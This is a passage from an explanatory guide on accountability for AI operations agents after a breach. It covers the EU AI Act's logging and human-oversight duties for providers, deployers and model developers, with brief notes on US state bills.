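After a breach, the trace helps to find the part that failed. If an assumption about a service was false, such as the one about the metrics service's clock, the team that runs that service is responsible for fixing it. If the gate lacked the canary rule, the contract's owner is responsible. An engineer who approved a bundle is responsible for problems visible in the bundle, but hardly for false evidence that neither they nor the gate could detect. None of this makes the model responsible, and the company remains answerable to its customers whichever team made the mistake.

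### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its duties on logs and human oversight mainly to high-risk systems. The high-risk category closest to operations agents is safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, to which the duties apply from December 2027. The Act's recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that controls cooling or fire protection in a data centre could therefore fall inside the category, but one that rolls back a slow checkout probably falls outside it.

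The Act divides the duties between different parties:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Build in automatic event logs and the means for people to oversee and stop the system; assess conformity before it enters service |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions for use; assign competent people to oversee it; monitor it; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
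| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the models with the greatest systemic risk, also evaluate them and report serious incidents |

A company that builds an agent on a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. It can't rely on the model developer's compliance to meet its own duties. For high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the Act doesn't require an outside audit at that point. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Replacing the model could count as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee the change in the first assessment and it affects compliance.

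In the United States, developers' duties likewise need to be distinguished from operators' duties. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, but would not itself require a shop to commission an audit. Before relying on that bill or on Illinois SB 315, a company should check the current text and status of each, and whether its duties fall on whoever trains a model or whoever runs an agent.
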